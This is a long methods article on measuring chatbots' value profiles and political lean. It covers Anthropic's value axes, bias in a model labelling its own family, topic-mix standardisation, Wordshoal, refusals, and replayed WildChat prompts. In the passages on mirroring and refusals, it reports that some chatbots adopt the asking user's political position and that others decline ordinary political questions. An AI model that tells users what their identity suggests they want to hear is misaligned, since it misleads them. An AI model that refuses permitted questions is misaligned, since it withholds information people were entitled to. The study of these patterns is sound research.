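### Differences between languages

Claude's replies differed most between languages on the Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution axes. They leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, playfulness and affirmation, and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian, where they more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Replies in Arabic were also the most deferential and brief, and those in English the most cautious and in-depth. Dutch replies leaned furthest towards candor, and Indonesian replies towards execution.

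Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. The company doesn't know the cause. Training data may be scarcer in some languages or come from different kinds of writing, and Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. If norms are the cause, some of the variation may be desirable. A polite phrase that sounds effusive in English may be ordinary courtesy in Hindi, and a labeller that counts it as warmth would then overstate the difference in how users experience the replies.

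The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for this kind of error by checking the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, and that the company still doesn't rule out some remaining bias. The content is the same in every version, so a change in the labels must come from the labeller or the translation. The sample is also large enough to be useful. If the positions of a conversation and its translation typically differ by half a standard deviation, 800 pairs would give the average shift a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for 100 pairs.

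However, the test covers only eight of the study's 20 languages. A translation also keeps much of the original's manner, so an English reply translated into Hindi may lack the courtesies Claude uses when answering a Hindi speaker directly. The test can show whether the labeller treats equivalent text differently across languages, but not whether it misreads conventions that appear only in text originally written in Hindi. Native speakers would have to label a sample of the original conversations to settle that.

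### A Claude model as the labeller

In both studies, Claude models labelled conversations with Claude models. Huang and colleagues accept that a Claude labeller may be predisposed to find values that its training emphasised, such as helpfulness. They add that it may also recognise the principles behind Claude's answers better than an outside model would, and that they tried to limit the bias through their prompts and the human check. The prompts don't mention Claude, although the labeller could often have recognised Claude's answers.

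How much labeller bias matters depends on the claim. A labeller that applies the helpfulness label too readily would inflate the 23.4% in the first study, but this would largely cancel out when the same labeller compares two models, unless the error is specific to one model's text. Sonnet 4.6 was both the labeller in the second study and one of the three models compared, so a tendency to label its own manner as warm would make it look warmer. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and such effects can run in either direction, since Popov found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked down its own family's writing. A manual review of the labels might miss a bias as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

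A second labeller from another company would be a better test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a separate study of even-handedness, repeated its grading on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. The researchers looked into this and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders applied different standards of even-handedness, which checks within one model family would not have revealed.

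Privacy makes this harder with real conversations, since Anthropic would have to send them to a competitor unless it ran another developer's open-weight model on its own servers. Outside researchers can't label the conversations themselves, even when they work with the company. In a pilot programme that Anthropic described in August 2026, its research partners could publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only aggregated results, not raw conversations. Outsiders can run the 2025 prompts on WildChat or other public text, which would test the labelling but not the results for Claude.

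### Axes whose ends are not opposites

Anthropic says that the more Claude expresses the values at one end of an axis, the less it tends to express those at the other. The Decoder reports this tendency for deference and caution and for warmth and rigor, but says that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

Opus 4.7's position of 0.23 towards depth could come from more values such as nuance, fewer such as compliance, or some of both. The distinction hardly matters when the two ends of an axis are true opposites, because more of one usually means less of the other. When they aren't, two models could have the same position for different reasons, and a new version could become both more candid and more focused on results without its position changing. Reporting each end separately would solve this, but it would require eight numbers per model instead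 of four.

### Do the profiles match people's impressions?

Anthropic says the results fit what people already thought of the models. Claude.ai users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff had described it as relatively transparent and humble, and Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch announcement. The company takes this as a sign that the method measures something real about the models.

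The agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is some evidence for the method, since a method based on noise would be unlikely to make Sonnet 4.6 the warmest of the three. But as The Decoder notes, it is not an independent check. Anthropic trained the models, wrote the descriptions, grouped the labels and named the axes. A match is also easy to find afterwards with only three models and many adjectives. The same launch announcement called Sonnet 4.6 honest, yet candor isn't among the leanings Anthropic highlights for it. In a more convincing test, people outside the company would compare unlabelled replies to the same requests, and researchers would record in advance which model they expect those people to find warmer, based on the axes.

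### These axes are not a left-right scale

The four axes measure how a reply treats the user and the task, not its political position. A model could move 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and still give the same account of tax policy, or move to the left on every political issue while remaining just as warm and brief.

This procedure was unlikely to produce a political axis, because most conversations aren't political and the search for axes favours labels that vary a lot across the whole sample. A label present in a share $p$ of conversations has a variance of $p(1-p)$. In the first study, that variance is 0.18 for "helpfulness" and at most 0.0004 for three quarters of the labels, including some with political overtones, such as "national security". Even after the researchers merged the labels into 339 groups, politics would have had to shape a large share of ordinary conversations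 to produce one of the four main axes.

The axes also don't show where rival chatbots or people would fall, because they were built from conversations with Claude. To compare developers, Anthropic has used scenarios that force a choice between values. Claude models more often prioritised "ethical responsibility", while OpenAI's models more often favoured efficiency. These answers come from tests rather than ordinary use, and the comparison draws on the scenarios where the models disagreed most, so it exaggerates the differences a typical user would see.

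Human surveys can supply the missing reference points for some values. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet on 55 items from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. Pourdavood poses each item both as a direct question and as a request for advice. For example, he asks Claude to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10 and, separately, to advise a parent whose son has just come out. The advice requests are closer to what Anthropic finds in its logs, and the survey shows where actual populations stand on the same issues. But because the researcher writes the questions, the results can't show how often these issues come up in ordinary use.

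## How the mix of topics moves the estimate

A position estimate for a chatbot usually averages thousands of replies on many subjects. If the chatbot leans further left on some subjects than on others, the average depends on how often each subject comes up. Users choose the subjects, and their interests can change within a week, so the estimate can shift even when the model stays the same.

### Splitting a change into two parts

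If $w_k$ is topic $k$'s share of the replies and $s_k$ is the average position of the replies on that topic, the average for the whole corpus is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The chatbot in this table has the same position on each topic in both months:

| Topic | Position | Share in month 1 | Share in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| Defence | +0.2 | 50% | 20% |
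| **Corpus average** | | **−0.20** | **−0.44** |

The average moves 0.24 to the left only because users ask more about criminal justice. Someone who saw only the two averages could easily report that the model had become more liberal.

With primes for the second period, any change in the average splits exactly into two sums:

$$\bar{s}' - \bar{s} = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{s_k + s'_k}{2} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{w_k + w'_k}{2}\,(s'_k - s_k)$$

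The first sum, the share part, comes from changes in the mix of topics. The second, the position part, comes from changes within topics. In the table, the share part is 0.3 × (−0.6) + (−0.3) × 0.2 = −0.24 and the position part is zero. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

A changing mix can also hide a real shift. If a new version had moved 0.24 to the right on both topics, to −0.36 and +0.44, the 80/20 mix would give an average of −0.20, the same as the old version's.

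With two topics, the share part is the change in one topic's share multiplied by the gap between the two positions (here 0.3 × −0.8). The mix therefore matters only if it changes and the model's position differs between topics. Both are common. Political traffic in WildChat jumped when the 2024 US election result came in, and models' positions vary by issue. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated frontier models' responses to 200 prompts from Reddit users. On average, every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. But on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative, and Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

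The raw average still correctly describes what users read that month, which is what matters for a study of the chatbot's influence, but it can't show whether the model changed.

### OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT

Most chatbot traffic isn't about politics, and including all of it can make any measure of political slant look tiny. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. OpenAI separately applied the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any signs of political bias.

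The important word is "all". If biased responses occur only in political conversations, then

$$\text{biased share of all responses} = \text{political share} \times \text{biased share of political responses}$$

OpenAI gives no rate for political responses alone. The table shows how high that rate could be under different assumptions about how much of the traffic is political.

| Political share of responses | Highest biased share of political responses consistent with 0.01% overall |
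|---|---|
| 3.3% | 0.3% (1 in 330) |
| 1% | 1% (1 in 100) |
| 0.1% | 10% (1 in 10) |

The first row uses the share of WildChat conversations that Zu counted as political. The last row might suit someone interested only in heated political exchanges, which are much rarer. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries and partly to the model's robustness, but the single percentage can't show how much each contributes.

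Even a very low rate can mean a lot of text. OpenAI reported a volume of 18 billion messages a week for July 2025. If each message got one response, 0.01% would be 1.8 million responses a week.

The figure would be even less useful for tracking change. If people started using ChatGPT more for coding and the political share of traffic fell from 3% to 1.5%, the overall rate would halve even if the political answers stayed the same. A rate for political responses alone would avoid this, but it would still depend on which political topics people raised and how they raised them. In the 500-prompt test, emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

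The score also measures a rate of bias rather than a political position, so a model could get the same score by leaning left or right. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, penalises personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, dismissal of the user's view and unjustified refusals.

### Wordshoal: one scale per debate

Political scientists had trouble with differences in topic when they tried to estimate legislators' positions from everything they had said. In *Measuring political positions from legislative speech*, Lauderdale and Herzog (2016) rank the causes of differences in word use between texts, from strongest to weakest, as language, style, topic and position. The stronger causes tend to obscure the weaker ones. Lauderdale and Herzog warn that existing methods perform poorly except on texts narrowly selected to cover the same issues in the same style.

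A US Senate debate on 23 December 2009, shortly before a party-line vote on the Affordable Care Act, illustrates how topic can move the estimate. Wordfish, which estimates positions from word frequencies, put most Democrats at one end of the scale and most Republicans at the other. But it placed Senators Conrad and Baucus, two Democrats who supported the bill, at the far Republican end. Conrad had opened by saying he would talk about the federal debt limit instead of health care, and in this debate it was mostly Republicans who used the words "debt" and "deficit". Baucus was managing the debate for his party and kept answering Republican arguments about the deficit and the constitution. Chatbots are in a similar position whenever a user changes the subject or asks for a reply to an argument.

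Lauderdale and Herzog's method, Wordshoal, has two stages. It first fits Wordfish to each debate separately, which gives speaker $i$ a position $\psi_{ij}$ in debate $j$. It then looks for the general positions $\theta_i$ that best account for all these separate results:

$$\psi_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the debate's own midpoint, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an error, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the debate follows the general dimension. If $\beta_j$ is negative, Wordfish happened to reverse the two ends in that debate, and the second stage corrects this. If $\beta_j$ is near zero, the debate hardly affects anyone's general position. In the 2007–2011 Irish Dáil, the absolute value of $\beta_j$ ranged from 0.942, for a bill on social welfare and pensions, to 0.001, for the late stages of a wildlife bill.

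The first stage starts afresh with each debate, so a word's meaning can vary between them. "Debt" may distinguish the parties in a debate on health care but not in one on the budget deficit, where nearly everyone uses it.

When Lauderdale and Herzog combined all of each Dáil member's speeches into one text and ran Wordfish on the results, the estimated positions had a correlation of only 0.31 with membership of the governing coalition. With Wordshoal, the correlation was 0.94. In the previous Dáil, it was 0.15 with Wordfish and 0.89 with Wordshoal.

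A researcher could apply Wordshoal to chatbots by treating each narrow question as a debate and each model version as a speaker. The number of replies on criminal justice would then not matter, because the method would compare the versions only with other models answering the same question. But the method needs several speakers per debate. Lauderdale and Herzog required at least five and had about twelve on average, while a comparison of chatbots may have only two or three.

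House style is a more serious obstacle, as it is for Wordfish. Wordshoal finds whatever most consistently separates the speakers across debates, and in Ireland this was the divide between government and opposition rather than between left and right. With chatbots, it could well be a habit such as hedging, because a model that hedges on rent control probably also hedges on defence.

### Text-based ideal points

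Wordshoal needs someone to sort the texts into debates first. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, proposed a model that finds the topics and the positions together. It treats the count of word $v$ in document $d$ as

$$y_{dv} \sim \text{Poisson}\Big(\sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kv}\,e^{x_a\eta_{kv}}\Big)$$

The letters have different meanings from those in Wordshoal. $\theta_{dk}$ is how much document $d$ is about topic $k$, and $\beta_{kv}$ is how often a neutral author uses word $v$ when writing about that topic. $x_a$ is the position of the document's author $a$, and $\eta_{kv}$ is how strongly the word's use on that topic depends on the author's position.

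In a topic on guns, for example, "gun" might have an $\eta$ of 0, "violence" −0.7 and "constitution" +0.7. An author at −1 would use "gun" as often as a neutral author, "violence" about twice as often ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$) and "constitution" about half as often. Writing a lot about guns raises $\theta_{dk}$, but only the choice of words within the topic moves the author's estimated position left or right.

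Vafa and colleagues compared the three methods on speeches and tweets by US senators. The table gives the correlations between each method's estimates and positions estimated from the senators' votes.

| Texts | Wordfish | Wordshoal | Text-based ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, 111th Senate | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Speeches, 112th Senate | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Speeches, 113th Senate | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
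| Tweets, 114th Senate | 0.87 | no debate labels | 0.94 |

Wordfish does surprisingly well on the tweets even though it does not account for topic, perhaps because senators' choice of topics partly reflects their politics.

The separation of topic from position is also incomplete. Jeff Sessions voted conservatively in the Senate, but the model placed his speeches near the middle, partly because of a speech attacking DACA, a programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Within the topics of that speech, the model's expected count for the word "DACA" was 1.04 for the most liberal senator and 0.04 for the most conservative. Mentioning the programme therefore moved Sessions towards the liberals, even though he opposed it. Deb Fischer, another conservative, appeared more moderate on Twitter than in her votes because she tweeted about equal pay for women.

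A chatbot's mention of DACA or equal pay would mostly reflect the user's question. The model also assigns each author a single position across all topics, which suits a senator who follows the party line better than a chatbot that leans left on healthcare and right on policing.

### Standardisation, regression and reweighting

If a judge model has already scored the replies, the simplest correction is standardisation. The researcher chooses one topic composition $w^*_k$ and applies it to every model or version $m$:

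$$\bar{s}^{*}_m = \sum_k w^*_k\,s_{mk}$$

With a 50/50 standard, both months in the first example come out at −0.20, and the false shift disappears.

The choice of standard is harmless in that example because nothing changed within the topics. It matters when a new version moves in different directions on different topics. Take a version that moves 0.3 to the right on criminal justice and 0.1 to the left on defence:

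| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Standardised to 50% criminal justice, 50% defence | +0.10 |
| Standardised to 80% criminal justice, 20% defence | +0.22 |
| Standardised to 20% criminal justice, 80% defence | −0.02 |
| Regression with one shift for all topics | +0.17 |

All of these figures are arithmetically correct, and no analysis of the replies could show which mix is right. A company that chose the standard mix after seeing the results could make this change look large or make it disappear. Companies should therefore publish the standard mix in advance and report the change for each topic alongside the average.

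The last row comes from a regression that predicts each reply's score from its topic and the model version. It uses 1,000 replies from each version, split between the two topics 50/50 for the old version and 80/20 for the new one. The regression estimates a single shift and gives the most weight to topics on which both versions have many replies. Letting the shift differ by topic avoids this weighting, but the researcher must then choose weights to combine the shifts, as in standardisation. Regression is convenient when there are many features to control for at once, and Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user-expressed values before comparing Claude models.

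Reweighting produces the same result as standardisation if topic is the only feature. To turn the 80/20 corpus into a 50/50 one, the researcher counts each reply on criminal justice as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a reply, and each reply on defence as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 replies. To match language, task and message length as well as topic, the researcher can use a classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to have come from one corpus or the other, then calculate the weights from those probabilities.

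All three corrections become unreliable when one corpus has few replies on a topic. If scores within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 replies give an unadjusted average with a standard error of about 0.016. Standardising an 80/20 corpus to 50/50 raises this to 0.020. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies are about defence, the standard error rises to 0.079, because those 10 replies determine half of the result. If none are about defence, standardisation has no defence position to use, and a regression estimate depends on the assumption that the shift on defence is the same as on other topics.

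### How fine should the topics be?

Standardising by broad topic does not correct for changes in what users ask about within each topic. Criminal justice, for example, could consist of police funding, where the chatbot's position is −0.8, and sentencing, where it is −0.4. If users first ask about the two equally and later ask about police funding three quarters of the time, the position on criminal justice moves from −0.6 to −0.7. Analysts who standardise by broad topic would mistake this shift for a change in the model.

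Splitting the topic fixes that error but leaves fewer replies in each group. OpenAI's test set has 100 topics with five political slants each. A corpus of 1,000 political replies sorted into the same 500 groups would average two replies per group, and many groups would have no replies from one version or the other. A reasonable compromise is to start with moderately fine topics, then split the largest ones further and see whether the estimate changes. If it keeps changing with each split, the remaining difference is probably due to the mix of topics.

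Topic labels should be based on the user's message, not the reply. If a model starts answering questions about crime by discussing racial inequality, its behaviour has changed. Labelling the reply would record this as a change in the mix of topics, and adjusting for that mix would then remove it from the estimate.

### A real case: four weeks with GPT-4.1

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, standardised a set of real conversations, though they were studying emotional support, not politics. The conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. Chu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to sort the users' messages into five states, such as distress with an external cause or a request for help, and the replies into seven types.

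Over the four weeks, the share of GPT-4.1's replies that asked a follow-up question fell by 6.2 percentage points. This may have happened because users brought different problems in later weeks. To test this, the researchers recalculated each week's rates with the mix of user states held at its week-1 level. The share then fell by 6.3 points, so the changing mix explained essentially none of the decline.

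This is a clear use of the method but not a demanding test of it. The mix of states showed no detectable shift from week to week (p = 0.58), so recalculating with the first week's mix could hardly have changed the result. The researchers also did not hold the mix of people fixed. With one conversation each per week, 110 people would have produced 440 conversations in four weeks, but there were only 386, so somewhat different people may have taken part each week. A further analysis that allowed each user a different baseline still found a decline when users were distressed by outside events or asked for help.

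Chu and colleagues acknowledge that users may disclose more within a state as the weeks pass. For example, a message about a bad day and one about a marriage ending could both count as distress with an external cause. They could measure only one change of this kind. It was small and would have made the decline look smaller than it was.

### Users who choose a model, and models that mirror users

Two models can receive questions on the same topics from very different people. Users choose a chatbot rather than being assigned one at random, and they decide whether to pay for a newer version or stay with a free one. Their politics may affect these choices.

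Legislators choose which debates to join, so Lauderdale and Herzog have a similar problem. They assume that this choice is unrelated to the positions legislators express, and call this "an obviously wrong, but nonetheless useful assumption". They therefore interpret their results as summaries of what legislators said in the debates they joined. An estimate from chatbot logs likewise describes a model's replies to the people who used it.

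The mix of topics would matter less if models answered everyone alike. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems to test whether they do. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk before asking about a topic and pressing twice for a direct answer. Because the identities were random, differences in the answers must come from how the system responds to them. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took the position of whichever type of user was asking. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for all users.

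If a model mirrors its users, the mix of users shifts the average just as the mix of topics does. For example, if replies on abortion average −0.3 for liberal users and +0.1 for conservative users, the overall average is −0.10 for an evenly divided audience and −0.22 for one that is 80% liberal. Standardising by topic doesn't remove this difference, because every reply is about abortion.

A researcher can add the user's politics to the standardisation, but only if the user has revealed them. Most people who ask what a bill does never mention how they vote. The model may still have clues from earlier in the chat or, in products with memory, from conversations that the researcher can't see. Mirroring also varies by topic, so the researcher has to adjust for each combination of topic and user group, which again splits the data into smaller groups.

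### Questions that the model declines

When a model declines a question, there is no position to score, so the question usually drops out of the average. If the model declines some kinds of questions more than others, the average changes even though the answers it does give stay the same.

For example, a model gets 100 questions on one topic. Its answers to 50 of them would score −0.5 and its answers to the other 50 would score +0.5, so when it answers everything its average is 0. A new version gives the same answers but declines 40 of the questions in the first group. Its average is now

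$$\frac{10 \times (-0.5) + 50 \times 0.5}{60} = +0.33$$

The new version appears to have moved well to the right. Refusals change what users get, so the versions really differ, but this difference is not a change in the positions they take.

Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, so an average over its answers would mostly describe its replies to one small group. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, so no average can be calculated. The count of refusals depends on the definition. Timoneda includes replies that discuss the question without taking a side, and argues that audits that count only explicit refusals miss much of this behaviour. For some purposes, though, a balanced answer is better treated as a position near the centre.

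Other studies show how much refusals can vary. The Washington think tank Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer (*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). Urman and Makhortykh, as cited by Timoneda, found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A corpus of its answers on Putin would therefore overrepresent English speakers, even if the set of questions did not.

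Researchers can work out how large the error could be by filling in extreme values for the missing answers. In the example, the average over the 100 questions would be −0.20 if all 40 declined questions had scored −1, and +0.60 if all had scored +1. This range includes the true value of 0, so the answers do not establish the apparent move to the right. The range widens as refusals increase, and for a model that seldom answers, the refusal rate is more informative than any estimated position.

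### Controls that the model has already influenced

Controlling for what users say to deal with mirroring is complicated in a conversation of several turns, because some of what users say is a response to the model.

For example, two chatbots, one warm and one reserved, might start with similar users. The warm one's first replies lead 60% of its users to talk about their feelings, and the reserved one's lead 20% to do so. Later in the conversation, both chatbots reply warmly to 80% of the users who talked about their feelings and to 30% of those who did not.

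| | Users who open up | Warm later replies, all users | Warm later replies, users who opened up | Warm later replies, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 60% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Reserved chatbot | 20% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Without controls, the chatbots differ by 20 percentage points in their later replies. Controlling for whether users opened up reduces the difference to zero, even though the chatbots caused all 20 points. If the warm chatbot had instead attracted people who were already more open, zero would be the correct estimate. An analyst cannot tell these two cases apart from the later messages alone.

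Controlling for topic can make two chatbots appear to differ when they don't. The few people who open up to a reserved chatbot are probably unusually open, so they aren't comparable to the larger group who open up to a warm one.

Anthropic's control for user-expressed values carries this risk to the extent that users express those values after Claude's first reply. The user states in Chu and colleagues' study carry the same risk, because their method explicitly allows a user's next state to depend on the chatbot's last reply. The risk probably did little harm in that study because the mix of states stayed nearly constant.

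In ordinary use, models may have only a small effect on the political opinions users express. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model, and the voters moved towards the model's position by 3.5 percentage points on average. The whole effect came from models that were explicitly instructed to argue for one side. When the models had no such instructions, the researchers detected no persuasion, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful. But users' attitudes may be harder to change than the tone or content of their next message, which the experiment did not measure in the way controls would.

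The safest control is the user's first message, written before the model has replied. It contains less information than the whole conversation, and in a product with memory it may still reflect earlier sessions. A company can avoid most of these difficulties by randomly assigning users to model versions and comparing all their conversations, without controlling for anything said after the assignment. Outside researchers can't do this because they have only logs of past conversations.

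## Holding the topic fixed with replayed prompts and paired articles

Standardisation and regression can only adjust for the topics that a researcher has labelled. Some studies avoid this limit by comparing texts that already share a subject. In a replay, researchers send the same recorded user prompts to several models and compare the responses. In a paired-article design, they compare two encyclopedias' articles on the same person or thing. Every text then has a counterpart, and the difference between sources A and B is an average over $n$ pairs:

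$$\hat d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{iB} - s_{iA})$$

where $s_{iA}$ and $s_{iB}$ are the scores of the two texts for prompt or subject $i$. Both sources have exactly the same mix of prompts or subjects, so a difference in that mix cannot contribute to $\hat d$. Pairing usually reduces random error too. A prompt that draws a left-leaning reply from every model moves both scores, and most of its effect drops out when one is subtracted from the other.

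### A thousand WildChat prompts and six sets of replies

Aldahoul and colleagues replayed prompts from the 1,019 short political conversations they had found among WildChat's American users. They sent the first substantive political question in each conversation to five models from five companies, and used the original reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as a sixth response.

Three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) saw each question with all six replies. The researchers identified the replies only by letters, which they shuffled separately for each judge. The judges labelled every reply conservative, neutral or liberal, and a label counted if at least two judges agreed on it. All three returned valid judgements for 883 of the questions. The net liberal lean in the last column is the liberal percentage minus the conservative one, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

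| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

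Although most replies from every model were neutral, the 17-point gap in net lean between Mistral Large 3 and the original replies is far too large to be chance. If the replies were independent, the standard error of such a gap would be 2 to 2.5 points, and pairing probably makes it smaller.

By the same arithmetic, Grok's net lean is indistinguishable from that of the original replies. Aldahoul and colleagues report that every replacement model differs significantly from the originals, but their test compares the shares of all three labels. Grok differs because a much smaller share of its replies are neutral.

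The models diverged most from the original replies on criminal justice reform, racial justice, the death penalty, economic inequality and free education. On these subjects, the judges typically called the original reply neutral and most of the new ones liberal.

### How far to trust the labels

The judges' agreement was modest, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38 between pairs. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

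$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is high here because most replies are neutral. If two judges each labelled 75% of replies neutral, 18% liberal and 7% conservative, they would agree 60% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 would correspond to agreement on about 75% of replies. That may sound adequate, but the net lean depends entirely on the minority of replies that are not neutral. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one figure.

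Anthropic and Mistral each made both a judge and a replayed model, and OpenAI made the third judge, GPT-4o, as well as the original replies, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe the judges as coming from laboratories not represented among the models under test. Under the majority rule, no judge could decide a label alone, and Mistral's own model came out as the most liberal. Still, the study doesn't rule out that GPT-4o's labels helped make the GPT replies look neutral.

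Showing six replies at once could also make each reply's label depend on the others. A mildly liberal reply may look neutral beside a strongly liberal one, so adding or removing a model could change the labels of the rest. Judging some of the replies one at a time would show whether this happened.

### Grok's offsetting positions

Grok had the highest share of conservative replies and the second-lowest share of neutral ones, so its low net lean came from strong positions that cancelled out. It leaned liberal on criminal justice and economic systems at about the same rate as the most liberal models. It was the only model to lean conservative on 90 prompts about war and the military, by 5.7 points, and it leaned conservative by 12.5 points on surveillance and privacy. Aldahoul and colleagues call this profile consistent with libertarian populism.

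About a third of the Grok replies labelled conservative came from 66 prompts for alternate history about the Nazis, which WildChat's users had requested fairly often. The judges labelled 59.4% of Grok's replies to these prompts conservative, or just under 40 replies. Without these prompts, Grok's net lean would be between 9 and 12 points instead of 7.

The label's meaning is also unclear for such prompts. A story in which Germany wins the war may contain a lot of nationalism without endorsing it, and the judges had no separate label for endorsement. Replaying prompts gives every model the same mix of topics, but that mix can still be strange.

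### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered different prompts

Aldahoul and colleagues also compare the original replies by model version. Their figures can be used to calculate the neutral shares for GPT-4 and the March version of GPT-3.5, and the liberal share and net lean for the June version.

| Version | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 8.2% | 75.0% | 16.8% | +8.6 |
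| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 1.9% | 86.7% | 11.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 77.9% | 12.1% | +2.1 |

They take the lower figure for GPT-4 as a sign that the newer model moved OpenAI's flagship product towards neutrality. But unlike in the replay, each version answered only the prompts that its own users sent, so a different mix of prompts could explain the gap. GPT-4 was also less often neutral than the June version of GPT-3.5, and its net lean was low partly because conservative replies offset liberal ones. Sending all the prompts to both models would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

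### The same study's votes, court cases and survey answers

The study's structured tests also hold the questions fixed by giving every model the same bills, cases and survey items, but the tests rank the models in different orders.

| Scale | Most liberal models | Least liberal models |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 |
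| Supreme Court cases | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini |
| Voter survey, 2022 | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Replayed prompts | Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 32B | Original GPT replies, Grok 4.1 Fast |

Like GLM 5 Turbo, Phi 3.5 MoE and Nemotron 3 120B change sides. Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal models on votes in Congress but among the least liberal on the survey. Nemotron 3 120B shifts in the opposite direction, ranking as more liberal on the survey than on the court cases.

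The comparison with people changes too. On votes, the models span nearly the whole gap between the parties. On court cases, all of them are to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. On the survey, even the least liberal model is to the left of the average woman in the sample, and about half of the models' positions on single issues are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's.

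This is partly because descriptions of bills and cases seldom make clear which side is conservative. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how consistently each model sided with one party's majority. The median variance was 0.99 for court cases, or about 55% of answers on one side and 45% on the other. For bills it was 0.66, or about 79% and 21%. A model that splits its court votes almost evenly gives a scaling method little information for placing it, so the survey's ranking of models is probably more meaningful than the court's.

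Only a few models were in both the survey and the replay. DeepSeek V4 Flash was at least as liberal as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all eight issues in the 2022 survey. On gun control, Claude was slightly to the right of the average strong Republican, while DeepSeek was level with the average strong Democrat. In the replay, Claude's net lean was 2.3 points more liberal than DeepSeek's, a difference that could easily be chance. Two models can therefore give clearly different survey answers but hardly differ in their replies to ordinary questions. Aldahoul and colleagues say the two approaches agree in direction but not issue by issue, which seems right.

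Fixed questions are most useful for comparing versions of one model. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same survey to the base and chat versions of three models, with the answer options in both orders. The chat version was further left than the base version by 1.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where about 7 points separate strong Democrats from strong Republicans. The questions were identical, so the shift must come from the later training or from how differently the two kinds of model handle a survey format.

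### Two biographies of the same politician

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, applied the paired-article design to American politicians. They collected the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026. On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected them again and added those of 452 more politicians, mostly current officeholders and candidates, for a total of 1,614.

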